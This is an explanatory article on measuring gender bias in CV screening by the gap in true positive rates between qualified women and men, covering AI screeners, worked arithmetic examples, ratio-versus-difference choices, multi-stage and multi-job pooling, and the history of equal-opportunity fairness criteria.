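# Measuring gender bias in CV screening by the true-positive-rate gap between qualified women and men

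## How a CV screener can be wrong, and for whom

CV screening is the stage of recruitment at which an employer decides, from written applications alone, who goes forward to an interview or a further test. People have long read the applications themselves, and many still do, but employers now often use software for the first reading when a vacancy draws hundreds or thousands of applications. Here, a *screener* is the recruiter or program that decides which CVs go forward.

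One way to test a CV screener for gender bias is to look only at qualified applicants, meaning those who meet the standard for the job whatever the screener decides. The tester calculates the share of qualified women who go forward and the share of qualified men who do. Each share is a true positive rate (TPR), and the women's TPR minus the men's is the TPR gap. Establishing who is qualified is a separate problem. If that is settled, the measure depends on what the screener produces and how it can go wrong.

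### From keyword filters to language models

The simplest screeners apply a fixed rule. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Its *Key findings* (2026) describe yes-or-no "kill questions" at the start of an application, such as whether the applicant has the legal right to work in the UK or a qualification that the job requires. The wrong answer ends the application, but the ICO does not count this as a "decision" in the legal sense because the system only enforces a static rule.

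Some employers screen CVs by keyword in an applicant tracking system, the software that stores and sorts their applications. *The Algorithmic Barrier* (2026) models older systems as functions that take a CV and return 1 for advance or 0 for reject, using search terms, weighted word counts and thresholds. Someone who writes "relational databases" where the rule looks for "SQL" may get a 0. The UK recruiters' trade body, the Recruitment and Employment Confederation, describes other tools in *Automated sifting tools*, guidance it wrote with a government centre for data ethics. These tools score or rank CVs, mostly from keyword searches, and recruiters use the score to decide whom to invite first.

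The developer of a trained classifier collects past applications and their outcomes, fits a statistical model that predicts the outcome from the CV, and runs new CVs through the model. If past recruiters favoured men, the model can learn to do so too. The best-known case is Amazon's machine-learning CV screener, the opening example in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026). When Amazon tested the screener, the company found that it perpetuated the technology industry's bias against women.

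General language models need no such training on an employer's own records. The user gives the model a job advertisement and a CV and asks for a decision. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) uses a simple prompt that tells the model to act as a hiring manager, gives it the posting and one candidate's profile, and requires a one-word answer, yes or no, on whether to call the candidate back. The study ran this prompt on fourteen models from eight providers, released between May 2023 and April 2026. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, suspect that many smaller companies and government agencies use such models "out of the box", though they add that business secrecy makes reliable statistics hard to get.

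*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) traces the field from rules, through neural networks that match people to jobs, to agents that search for candidates and operate other software. It notes that working systems keep their keyword search, hard filters and human review as newer parts are added. A screener is therefore often a chain of stages, and errors accumulate from one to the next. If a keyword filter passes 90% of qualified applicants and a language model then passes 80% of those, only 72% of qualified applicants get through. Testing the language model alone misses everyone the filter removed.

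The form of the answer matters as well. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, gave four language models 210 synthetic CVs written for 14 jobs and asked for judgements in six forms:

- shortlist or reject;
- a grade from 1 to 5;
- a score from 0 to 100;
- a checklist of qualifications, each present, absent or unclear;
- the stronger of two CVs, or a tie;
- a ranking of four CVs.

Scores, yes-or-no decisions and comparisons gave inconsistent results. For a software engineering job, one model's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications from the CV. When asked for a yes or no, the same model shortlisted every version of the CV. When comparing two CVs, all four models picked the stronger one more often if it came second, and two picked it less than half the time if it came first.

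Each of these outputs is used to decide whether an applicant gets an interview. If the system gives scores, the employer sets a cutoff, and candidates who score above it pass. If it gives a ranking, the employer interviews the top candidates until the places run out, so an applicant's chances depend partly on who else applied. Cutoffs do not carry over from one system to another. Roy and colleagues found that the cutoff that best reproduced each model's own yes-or-no answers ranged from 53 to 73, so a CV that scored 60 would probably be shortlisted by one model and rejected by another.

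It is uncertain how many employers use AI to screen CVs. The most useful current figures come from SHRM, a US association of human-resources professionals, which surveyed members of its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. It found that 39% of organisations used AI in HR and 27% used it in recruiting; among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used it in HR. (The report gives its sample as 1,908 people in one place and 1,722 in another.) Recruiting includes tasks such as scheduling interviews, so the share that screens CVs with AI is presumably below 27%. Other figures are much higher. Resume Genius, which sells CV-writing tools, surveyed 1,500 US hiring managers and hiring team members in 2026 and reported that 58% used AI to screen CVs. Castleman and colleagues repeat a figure of roughly 90% of employers, but qualify it with "allegedly". The figures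 may differ partly because big employers have many hiring managers, so a survey of people will tend to show more use than a survey of organisations.

### Four outcomes and five rates

Cross what the applicant is with what the screener does, and there are four possible outcomes.

| | Screener passes | Screener rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Qualified** | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| **Unqualified** | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

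"Positive" means only that the screener passed the person, and "true" means that the decision was correct. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) also divides hiring decisions into two kinds of success and two kinds of failure, and treats qualification as a characteristic the employer cannot observe directly. The screener has to infer it from the CV.

In a hypothetical example, an employer receives 1,000 applications, 400 from women and 600 from men. Among the applicants, 100 women and 200 men are qualified. The screener passes 60 qualified and 40 unqualified women, and 150 qualified and 30 unqualified men.

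| | Qualified, passed (TP) | Qualified, rejected (FN) | Unqualified, passed (FP) | Unqualified, rejected (TN) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Women** | 60 | 40 | 40 | 260 | 400 |
| **Men** | 150 | 50 | 30 | 370 | 600 |
| **Everyone** | 210 | 90 | 70 | 630 | 1,000 |

Five rates summarise such a table. With N for the number of applicants, and with the bottom row as the example, they are:

| Rate | In words | In symbols | Whole pool |
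|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of applicants who are qualified | (TP + FN) / N | 300 / 1,000 = 30% |
| Selection rate | Share of applicants whom the screener passes | (TP + FP) / N | 280 / 1,000 = 28% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | Share of the qualified whom the screener passes | TP / (TP + FN) | 210 / 300 = 70% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Share of the unqualified whom the screener passes | FP / (FP + TN) | 70 / 700 = 10% |
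| Precision | Share of those passed who are qualified | TP / (TP + FP) | 210 / 280 = 75% |

The base rate describes the applicants and would be the same under any screener. The other four also depend on the screener. TPR and precision are easy to confuse because both have the 210 qualified people who passed as their numerator. TPR divides that number by all qualified applicants, including those the screener rejected, while precision divides it by everyone who passed. Computer scientists often call TPR *recall*. The false negative rate is 1 − TPR, here 30%.

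Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is not on the list because it can be high even when a screener does badly on qualified applicants. Unqualified applicants are the majority in most pools, and a screener can score well by being right about nearly all of them. Accuracy here is 84%, but a screener that rejected all 1,000 applicants would still score 70%.

The same formulas can be applied to one row at a time. The screener advances 60 of the 100 qualified women and 150 of the 200 qualified men.

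### Who bears each error

A false negative and a false positive count equally as prediction errors, but they affect people differently. The 90 qualified applicants whom the screener wrongly rejects each lose the chance of a job they could have done, before any interview at which they might have corrected the mistake. Wrongly passing 70 unqualified applicants harms the employer, which wastes interviewers' time if the interview exposes the mistake and makes a poor hire if it does not. It can also harm other applicants. If the employer has exactly 280 interview places, each unqualified person who gets one takes a place that could have gone to one of the 90.

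Work written from the employer's side tends to focus on the errors that hurt the employer. *Efficient candidate screening under multiple tests and implications for fairness* (2019) models an employer who wants to limit false positives, meaning unskilled people who are hired. Cofone and Strandburg observe that when applicants game a system and get favourable decisions they don't deserve, the decision-maker must either screen further or make worse decisions.

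A wrong rejection harms the employer much less when good applicants are plentiful. The ICO gives the example of a company that receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate roles. If the invented pool were competing for 20 jobs, the screener would send 210 qualified people to interview, and the employer could fill every post without noticing that another 90 were missing. An employer with only three qualified applicants for a specialist post would be harmed far more by losing two of them. Castleman and colleagues also warn that, at firms with hundreds of thousands of applications for a single posting, a model that misjudges close cases could turn away thousands of qualified people, harming both the firm and the applicants.

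Even a serious wrong rejection is hard to detect. After the interviews, the employer can work out that about a quarter of the 280 people it interviewed were unqualified. The screener's precision is therefore about three quarters, and calculating it requires no information about anyone else. Calculating the TPR also requires the number of false negatives, and the employer can't tell which of the 720 rejected CVs are the 90 false negatives and which are the 630 the screener was right to reject. To estimate the TPR, the employer would have to interview some of the people it rejected. A random sample of 72 would include about nine qualified people.

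A firm usually sees outcomes only for the applicants it selects, a problem economists call selective labels. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) uses a firm's records, which hold the demographic details of every applicant but offers and hires only for those who had an interview. When a new algorithm picks someone the firm never interviewed, the data cannot show whether the pick was good. In the model of *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022), the firm learns the true quality only of the people it hires, although the paper mentions that a rejected applicant's productivity might later show at a competitor. LatticeFlow AI, a company that sells AI evaluations, concludes in its test description *Candidate Screening Bias* that the harms are asymmetric, because a false "no match" hurts the candidate directly while the organisation may never learn of it.

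This lopsided feedback can make a screener worse for qualified applicants over time. An employer who adjusts it based on interviews reacts to the 70 unqualified applicants who passed, not the 90 qualified ones who were rejected. Raising the cutoff will usually reduce the first number and increase the second, and most of what the employer can observe will look better. *The Algorithmic Barrier* attributes this pattern to older keyword systems, whose strict matching limits false positives but produces more false negatives. Its evidence is a simulation on data built to contain varied vocabulary, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often this happens with real employers.

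How much a wrong rejection harms a candidate depends on what other employers do. Suppose a qualified applicant has a 30% risk of wrong rejection at each of three employers. If the three judge independently, the chance that all of them reject her is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If all three use one screener that always gives the same answer, the chance is 30%. Real cases lie somewhere between. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examined employers that relied on a single vendor's algorithm and found correlated outcomes, with more applicants rejected everywhere than independent decisions would produce. In the largest earlier study of first-round screening at US employers, callbacks were consistent with independent decisions. This contrast suggests that the shared vendor explains the correlation, though the two data sets also differ in other ways.

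A screener can also decline to decide. Castleman and colleagues let nine models abstain when comparing two CVs, one of which was plainly better. For the median model, 93% of the errors were abstentions and only 7% were choices of the weaker candidate. The researchers favour abstention in hiring because it sends doubtful cases to a person, which takes some staff time but spares the candidate a wrong rejection. This works only if someone reads the case. The ICO found the tension between efficiency and meaningful human involvement most noticeable when employers were rejecting people, and the summary of its full report, *Recruitment rewired*, concludes that many employers with automated recruitment are probably relying on solely automated decisions for part of the process. In a survey of companies reported by the trade publication HR Dive, only 26% required human oversight of every rejection.

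## Defining the gap between qualified women and qualified men

The TPR gap is a difference between two conditional probabilities. With a vertical bar for "given", they are:

- TPR of women = P(passed | qualified, woman)
- TPR of men = P(passed | qualified, man)
- TPR gap = TPR of women − TPR of men

In the invented pool, the rate is 60/100 = 0.60 for qualified women and 150/200 = 0.75 for qualified men, so the gap is −15 percentage points. A negative gap means that qualified women get through less often than qualified men. A gap of zero satisfies the fairness criterion that computer scientists call equal opportunity. *Choose Your Lenses* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) uses a theoretical CV filter as its example of a measure with a clear meaning, because a gap that favours men means the system is overlooking qualified women.

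The gap also converts into a number of people. At the men's rate, 75 of the 100 qualified women would have passed, but only 60 did, so the screener rejected 15 more qualified women. This number equals the gap in percentage points only because the pool has exactly 100 qualified women. With 40, the same gap would mean six extra rejections.

Closing the gap might let fewer than 15 more qualified women through. In *Resource-constrained Fairness*, Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024) point out that once an employer has used all its places, it can select more of one group only by selecting fewer of another. If the screener still passes 210 qualified people in total, equal rates mean passing 70% of the qualified candidates of each gender, which is 70 women (ten more than before) and 140 men (ten fewer).

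A negative gap also reduces women's share of the qualified applicants who remain. Women are a third of the qualified applicants in the pool but only 60 of the 210 who pass, or 29%. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov et al., 2019) proves that this must happen when a gender makes up less than half of the qualified people and has the lower TPR. The same arithmetic applies to a majority, but the paper focuses on minorities because the screener then makes an existing imbalance worse.

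A tester can measure the gap using rejections instead. The false negative rates are 0.40 for qualified women and 0.25 for qualified men, a gap of +0.15. This gap always has the same size as the TPR gap and the opposite sign, because each false negative rate is one minus the TPR.

The sign also needs care because authors subtract in different orders. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) works through an example in which 180 of 230 men and 120 of 210 women get a correct positive decision. It subtracts the women's rate from the men's and gives the difference as 0.21, which is −0.21 in the convention used here. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* subtracts in the same order, but its rates cover all the candidates tested, not only the qualified ones.

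### Difference or ratio

Dividing one rate by the other gives a different picture from subtracting. The table compares two made-up screeners with the invented pool.

| Women's TPR | Men's TPR | Difference | Ratio of TPRs | Ratio of false negative rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.50 | 1.06 |
| 0.85 | 0.90 | −0.05 | 0.94 | 1.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.75 | −0.15 | 0.80 | 1.60 |

In each of the first two rows, the screener rejects five more qualified women per hundred than qualified men. But a qualified woman is half as likely as a qualified man to get through in the first row, and 94% as likely in the second. The last column, which compares rejection rates, reverses the order of these rows. By that measure the first screener appears almost unbiased, while the second rejects qualified women one and a half times as often as qualified men. Anyone who reports a ratio therefore has to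 say whether it compares pass rates or rejection rates. The difference is the same size for both, and only its sign changes.

*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) argues for using ratios to compare rates of harm, such as the false negative rate. Harm rates of 0.51 and 0.50 differ by one percentage point, and so do rates of 0.02 and 0.01, but in the second case one group is harmed at twice the rate of the other. A difference can also shrink merely because a system improves for everybody. Suppose the employer in the invented pool improves its screener, and the false negative rate falls from 0.40 to 0.20 for women and from 0.25 to 0.10 for men. The difference narrows from 15 points to 10, but the ratio of qualified women's risk of rejection to qualified men's rises from 1.6 to 2.

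Than concedes, however, that when both rates are tiny, trivial fluctuations can produce a large ratio, and proposes a minimum value for the denominator. Žliobaitė (2015), in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, recommends against using ratios at all. Žliobaitė generated sets of 10,000 artificial records with a known amount of discrimination and checked how well each measure recovered it. When positive decisions were rare, the ratios indicated heavy discrimination where there was almost none. Ratios are also lopsided because disadvantage to one group falls between 0 and 1, while disadvantage to the other can range from 1 to infinity.

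The plain difference did badly in some of these tests as well. With 90% of people in the protected group and 90% of decisions positive, it stayed near zero even when discrimination was close to the maximum. Žliobaitė therefore prefers to divide the difference by the largest value it could take, given the sizes of the groups and the number of positive decisions. The survey does this for decisions about everyone, but the method can also be applied to qualified applicants alone. In the invented pool, 210 qualified people pass. The worst outcome for women would be if all 200 qualified men passed but only ten qualified women did, a gap of 90 points. The actual gap of 15 points is a sixth of that maximum.

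None of these measures is best for every purpose. The difference shows how many more qualified candidates per hundred are rejected in one group than in the other, while the ratio compares the two groups' chances of being selected. Publishing both rates, with the numbers of qualified women and men they are based on, lets readers calculate whichever measure they want.

### Shortlists and rankings

When a screener ranks applicants for *k* interview places, a group's TPR is the share of its qualified applicants who appear in the top *k*. Search engine researchers call this recall at *k*.

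A limit on interview places can lower the highest TPR the screener can achieve. If the employer in the invented pool has only 30 places for 300 qualified people, the overall TPR cannot exceed 10%, even if the ranking is perfect. Suppose the top 30 contains 8 qualified women, 20 qualified men and 2 unqualified people. The TPR is then 8/100, or 0.08, for women and 20/200, or 0.10, for men. The gap shrinks from −15 points to −2, while the ratio stays at 0.80.

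A smaller gap can be misleading. If all 28 qualified people in the top 30 were men, the rates would be 0 for women and 0.14 for men. The gap would be −14 points, smaller than that of the original screener, even though the original passed 60 qualified women and this one passed none. Gaps measured with different numbers of places are not comparable unless the tester adjusts for this, for instance with Žliobaitė's division by the maximum. Goethals and colleagues found that another fairness measure, the difference in selection rates, similarly depends on the share of people selected. When they applied several standard bias-reduction methods to an income dataset, the measured fairness varied widely as they changed that share.

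An employer may not know in advance how far down the list its recruiters will read, so Rastogi and Joachims (2023), in *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty*, ask for equal rates at every *k*, the number of candidates read. They estimate the number of qualified people in a group by adding up a model's probabilities that each member is qualified. This requires no label for each person, but the probabilities have to be accurate within each group. In their example, group A has 17 candidates, group B has 8, and each group has an expected four qualified people. Taking the four candidates with the highest probabilities selects an expected 3.3 qualified people from A and none from B, a gap of 83 percentage points. Taking candidates in proportion to group size reduces the gap to 50 points. Their own method reduces it to 15 points by picking, at each step, the best remaining candidate from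 whichever group keeps the rates closest, but the expected number of qualified people selected falls from 3.3 to 3.0.

A simpler check is possible when everyone near the top of the list is qualified. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019), which describes LinkedIn's search tool for recruiters, treats everyone who matches the search criteria as qualified and draws its top results from that set. Equal opportunity then means that women's share of the top results equals their share of the qualified candidates. In the invented pool, women would get 10 of 30 places. *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (2025) simplifies the check further by using data in which the underlying scores are balanced by gender, which is rare in real applicant pools. It can then measure bias directly from the proportion of women on the shortlist.

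Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, change the denominator of the true-positive rate. They argue that qualified people whom the employer had too few places to select should not affect the fairness requirement, so they divide the number of qualified people selected from a group by the number the employer could have selected had it given that group every place. They make this change because, when places are scarce and a model has much less information about one group, ordinary equal opportunity can give most places to that group and greatly reduce the number of qualified people selected. With two groups, their version guarantees selecting at least half as many qualified people as an unconstrained ranking would.

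In the invented pool, however, this version compares the numbers of qualified women and qualified men who get through, not the shares. If the ranking could identify qualified people perfectly, the employer could fill all 30 places with qualified women or all 30 with qualified men, so the denominator is 30 for both. The adjusted rates are 8/30 and 20/30. They would be equal only if the same number of qualified women and qualified men got through, even though the pool has twice as many qualified men.

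### Several stages

When screening has several stages, their TPRs multiply, provided that each one after the first covers only the qualified people who survived the stage before. The invented pool's results could have come from a keyword filter followed by a language model:

| | Qualified women passed | Qualified men passed | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Keyword filter** | 80 / 100 = 0.80 | 180 / 200 = 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.89 |
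| **Language model** | 60 / 80 = 0.75 | 150 / 180 = 0.83 | −0.08 | 0.90 |
| **Both stages** | 60 / 100 = 0.60 | 150 / 200 = 0.75 | −0.15 | 0.80 |

The ratios multiply (0.89 × 0.90 = 0.80), but the differences sum to about −18 points, while the true gap is −15. Ratios are therefore a good choice for tracing a gap to particular stages. A vendor that tested only the language model would report a gap of −8 points, about half the gap that applicants face.

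*Fair Pipelines* (2017) sets out this multiplication for a two-stage hiring process and notes that the rates multiply only if the tester measures both stages on people who meet the final standard. The first stage may have a different target, such as finding people worth interviewing rather than people worth hiring. If the maker of a keyword filter counts anyone whose CV contains the required words as qualified, the filter's TPR may be close to 100% for both genders and cannot be used in this calculation.

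Disparities at different stages can also cancel out. Suppose the keyword filter passes 80% of qualified women and 90% of qualified men, and the language model then passes 90% of the remaining women and 80% of the remaining men. Overall, 72% of each group passes. *From Models to Systems* (2024) describes earlier research that counts such a pipeline as fair, because that research requires equal opportunity only in the final outcome. But the gap is zero only because the two disparities offset each other. If the employer replaced the language model with one that passed qualified women and men at equal rates, the filter's disparity would reappear in the final outcome.

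### Several jobs

Someone who is qualified for one job may not be qualified for another, so an employer with many vacancies has a TPR gap for each. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculate the gap separately for each occupation. Accuracy also varies between jobs. Castleman and colleagues found that language models judged CVs more accurately for software engineers than for nurse practitioners and wind turbine technicians.

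A screener's gaps across many jobs can be summarized in several ways. In the mean, gaps in opposite directions cancel, so a screener with a gap of −20 points for one job and +20 for another has a mean gap of zero. Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, instead use the root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared gap and equals 20 points in this example. They chose it because it gives large gaps more weight than small ones, and they also report the largest single gap to show the worst case. The root mean square discards the sign, so a screener with a gap of −20 points for both jobs would also score 20, although it disadvantages women in both. Reporting the mean as well shows which gender the gaps favor overall. Chance gaps in jobs with few qualified applicants also inflate the root mean square, because they don't cancel.

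Orgad and Belinkov also summarize the gaps by their sum and by the correlation between each occupation's gap and the percentage of women in it. They tested how much these summaries depend on the make-up of the test data, using a model that predicts people's occupations from online biographies. When they rebalanced the test set so that every occupation had as many women as men, the correlation for the TPR gap moved only from 0.78 to 0.75, while the correlation for the precision gap went from 0.71 to −0.80 or lower. The TPR result is stable because of how TPR is defined. Doubling the number of qualified women in a job, with the same mix of CVs, doubles both the number who pass and the number they are divided by, so the TPR stays the same.

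That protection disappears if the tester pools the jobs before calculating a single gap. Suppose the invented pool combines applicants for two jobs, A and B.

| | Qualified women passed | Qualified men passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Job A** | 40 / 50 = 80% | 140 / 175 = 80% | 0 |
| **Job B** | 20 / 50 = 40% | 10 / 25 = 40% | 0 |
| **Pooled** | 60 / 100 = 60% | 150 / 200 = 75% | −15 points |

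There is no gap within either job. The pooled gap of −15 points exists because half the qualified women but only an eighth of the qualified men applied for job B, where the screener rejects most qualified applicants. Qualified women in this pool do get through less often, but changing how the screener treats women's CVs would not help them. The employer would have to ask why the screener rejects so many qualified applicants for job B.

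Pooling can also hide a gap. In a second pool of the same size, the screener passes qualified women less often in both jobs:

| | Qualified women passed | Qualified men passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Job A** | 60 / 80 = 75% | 85 / 100 = 85% | −10 points |
| **Job B** | 5 / 20 = 25% | 45 / 100 = 45% | −20 points |
| **Pooled** | 65 / 100 = 65% | 130 / 200 = 65% | 0 |

Here most of the qualified women applied for the job with the higher pass rate, which exactly offsets their disadvantage within each job. The mean of the two gaps is −15 points, but it weights the jobs equally even though four times as many qualified women applied for A as for B. Weighting each gap by the number of qualified women gives −12 points, which means that at the men's rates for the same jobs, 77 qualified women would have passed instead of 65.

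*Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, found almost identical shortlist rates for women and men in one of three salary bands. In the other two, the women's rate was 79% and 83% of the men's. An average over the three bands would have hidden the near-equal rates in the first and understated the disparity in the other two. These rates cover all candidates, not only the qualified, so they are not TPRs.

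Žliobaitė recommends dividing people into groups with similar qualifications before comparing outcomes, and warns that the choice of groups needs a sound justification. Grouping by job is natural because each job has its own standard. Finer groupings, such as by vacancy, are more debatable. If an employer assigns women to the vacancies with the lowest pass rates, comparing only within vacancies will leave out the effect of that assignment.

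### What the number leaves out

The gap doesn't measure how the screener treats unqualified applicants. The screener in the invented pool passes 40 of the 300 unqualified women, but the gap would still be −15 points if it passed none of them or all of them. Orgad and Belinkov suggest that someone testing a CV filter might tolerate a difference between women's and men's false positive rates more readily than a TPR gap, because a TPR gap involves rejecting people who could do the job. This is a judgement about which harm matters more, and it can't be made by measuring the gap.

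The TPR also leaves out people who never applied. Suppose an advertisement had put off another 100 qualified women. They would not appear in the denominator, so the women's TPR would still be 60 out of 100. The advertisement could even make the screener look better. If the women least confident about their CVs stayed away, those who applied might pass at a higher rate than all 200 would have.

A comparison between women and men also leaves out applicants who are neither. In the Barcelona audit, the agency shortlisted 3.5% of non-binary candidates, compared with 11.9% of men, and forwarded no non-binary candidates to an employer during the period studied. A separate TPR for this group would have to be calculated from its qualified candidates, and there may be very few of them.

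Finally, the same gap can have different causes. A screener might reject qualified women more often than qualified men because it responds to their names, because it searches for words that are more common in men's CVs, or because more women applied for a job with a low pass rate. Any of these could produce true-positive rates of 0.60 for women and 0.75 for men. Each needs a different remedy, and distinguishing them requires evidence about how the screener responds to particular CVs.

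## Why equal chances for the qualified: the argument and its critics

A TPR gap of −15 points means that a screener rejects qualified women more often than qualified men. Calling this unfair requires a further argument. Psychologists developed most of that argument between 1966 and 1976, in a dispute over employment tests and college entrance exams, and computer scientists arrived at the same rule again in 2016.

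### From Guion to Cole

After the Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed employment discrimination in the US, researchers tried to define when a test discriminates. In 1966, the psychologist Robert Guion proposed that discrimination is unfair when people with the same probability of succeeding in a job have different probabilities of getting it. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) traces today's fairness criteria to this debate. Hutchinson and Mitchell note that Guion saw a difficulty with his own definition, because employers can observe whether someone they hire succeeds, but not the person's probability of succeeding.

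Guion's rule compares applicants who look equally promising. A TPR comparison covers the applicants who would in fact succeed, including those who did not look promising, and measures what share of them got through in each group. The two rules agree when the test is perfect but can conflict when it is not. Some people with a 30% chance of success would succeed, and an employer who follows Guion's rule may reject all of them. A group with a larger share of its capable people at 30% will then have a lower TPR.

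In 1971 Richard Darlington compared several definitions by writing each as a statement about correlations. One of them comes close to the later rule:

r(group, score) = r(group, success) × r(score, success)

By this definition, a test is fair if group membership has no connection with the score beyond what success in the job explains. An earlier definition, by Anne Cleary, counts a test as fair if its predictions are not consistently too high or too low for any group. In Darlington's notation, the first definition sets the correlation between group and score equal to the correlation between group and success multiplied by the correlation between score and success. Cleary's definition divides by that last correlation instead. If group and success correlate at 0.2, and score and success at 0.5, Cleary's definition allows a correlation of 0.4 between group and score, while the first allows only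 0.1. This difference grows as the correlation between score and success weakens.

Darlington recommended neither. He wanted institutions to decide openly how much they valued selecting members of a particular group and to build that value into the standard. Even so, *A Comparison of Three Models for Determining Test Fairness*, a 1978 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, credits him with the rule that successful people in each group should have the same chance of being selected.

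Nancy Cole, in *Bias in Selection*, stated that rule directly and defended it. Her 1972 report for the American College Testing Program, which she followed with a journal article in 1973, calls it the equal opportunity model:

Pr₁(X > X₁ | Y > Yₚ) = Pr₂(X > X₂ | Y > Yₚ)

X is the test score, and X₁ and X₂ are the cutoffs for the two groups. Y is later performance, and Yₚ is its lowest satisfactory level. Each side of the equation is a TPR. If a potentially successful member of one group has an 80% chance of selection, a potentially successful member of the other must have the same chance.

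Her main reason is that the institution, rather than the applicants, should bear the consequences of a bad test. When a test gives little information about the members of a group, the institution's prediction for each of them stays close to the group's average, and few reach a high predicted score. Selecting by predicted success then penalises the whole group for a weak test. In one of Cole's hypothetical cases, 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 places. Selection by predicted performance picks nobody from the minority, although 15.9% of them could succeed. Cole thought that an applicant in this position would rightly blame the institution for failing to find a better predictor. Under her rule, the institution has to make up for a poor test by selecting more people from the group. In this case, that lowers the share of selected people who succeed from 81% to 75%.

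Cole accepted that an institution's interest can sometimes outweigh the applicant's. An institution that invests a lot of time or money in each person it selects has good reason to want the people most likely to succeed. This exception only slightly weakens her argument at the CV stage, where passing an applicant usually commits the employer only to an interview.

Hutchinson and Mitchell report that research on such definitions largely stopped after 1976. Competing criteria had multiplied, and nobody could show which to prefer. Cole herself wrote in 2001 that three decades of work had produced no analysis that could settle whether a test was fair.

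### The same rule in machine learning

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, reached Cole's rule from a different direction. Their reference list goes back only to 2007 and includes none of the testing debate. They consider a program that predicts an outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay, and require that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group:

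Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

Ŷ is the decision, Y is the true outcome, and A is the group. The condition relaxes equalized odds, which also requires equal false positive rates.

Hardt and colleagues defend the rule partly because it never forbids a perfect screener. If the employer in the invented example had 300 places and a screener that made no mistakes, it would pass all 100 qualified women and all 200 qualified men, so both TPRs would be 100%. But a rule requiring equal selection rates would prohibit this screener, because it would pass a quarter of all the women and a third of all the men. Hardt and colleagues find it hard to see how a decision that matches the actual outcome could be discriminatory.

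Hardt and colleagues also argue that the rule gives the employer a reason to improve its predictions, which turns Cole's point about poor tests into one about incentives. An employer that cares only about its own costs may not bother to learn how to recognise good candidates from a small group. If it must give them equal chances, it has to lower the bar for the group it predicts badly, and so interviews more unqualified people. Better data would let it interview fewer of them. Only the employer can collect that data, so Hardt and colleagues think it reasonable for the employer to bear the burden of uncertainty.

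The incentive to predict well for women is weaker when few women apply. The employer loses less by predicting a small group badly, and may find it cheaper to accept that loss than to improve the screener. An employer could also equalise the rates by treating qualified men worse. A screener that rejected everyone would satisfy the rule, with a TPR of zero for both genders, which is why Hardt and colleagues look for the most accurate predictor among those that meet the condition.

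### The argument in steps

Put together, these reasons amount to an argument that a TPR gap measures a wrong:

1. An applicant who could do the job has a claim to fair consideration for it.
2. A screener that rejects her defeats that claim, and this is the harm that matters most.
3. If a screener does this to a larger share of qualified women than of qualified men, it wrongs women.
4. The TPR gap measures the difference between the two shares.

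The last step is true by definition once the tester knows who is qualified. The others are open to dispute.

### When there are too few places

If 300 qualified people apply for 20 jobs, most must be turned down, so being qualified cannot entitle anyone to a job. Cole accepts this, but she thinks a potentially successful applicant deserves fairness in selection, meaning the same chance as others who would succeed. Similarly, someone with a lottery ticket has no right to the prize, but she can object if her ticket has worse odds than the others.

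The reason for giving everyone who meets the standard the same odds is less obvious. Many people would say that an outstanding applicant has a better claim than a barely adequate one. Cole's formula divides performance at a pass point and ignores differences above it, though she acknowledges that institutions often care about degrees of success. In *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* (1994), the psychologist Linda Gottfredson attacks applying the rule to employment tests, objecting that it treats minimally acceptable and exceptional workers as equally able.

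How much the differences between qualified applicants matter depends on whether the employer means to interview all of them. If so, the employer can compare them at interview, and a qualified applicant whom the screener rejects has clear grounds for complaint. If the employer will interview only 30 of the 300, the screener has to choose among qualified people, and a gap between women and men might arise because it chose the strongest. The tester could respond by setting a higher standard for "qualified", but the argument for equal chances would then depend on where the tester sets it.

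A private employer might also deny that it owes anyone an interview. Cole thought her rule was hardest to resist for public bodies, because she found it difficult to rank their interest in successful recruits above an applicant's right to an equal chance. But the argument can rest on the weaker premise that an employer who invites people to apply owes it to them not to give some of them worse chances because of their sex, even if it owes nobody an interview. This premise is comparative, so the argument then depends more on the step from a group's rate to the conclusion that applicants were wronged.

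### Group rates and individual treatment

In 2021 the philosopher Brian Hedden challenged that step with an example about coins. Each person is in one of two rooms and has a coin labeled with the true probability that it will land heads. A program reads the label and predicts heads if the probability is above one half. Nobody could predict better, and the program does not use information about which room a person is in.

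The rooms can still have different error rates. Suppose one room has ten coins with a 90% chance of heads and ten with a 10% chance, while the other has ten at 60% and ten at 40%. About ten coins will land heads in each room. The program will have predicted heads for about nine of those ten in the first room, but only about six in the other. The TPR gap is 30 points, yet the program does not seem to have treated anyone unfairly. Hedden concluded that fairness does not require equal error rates.

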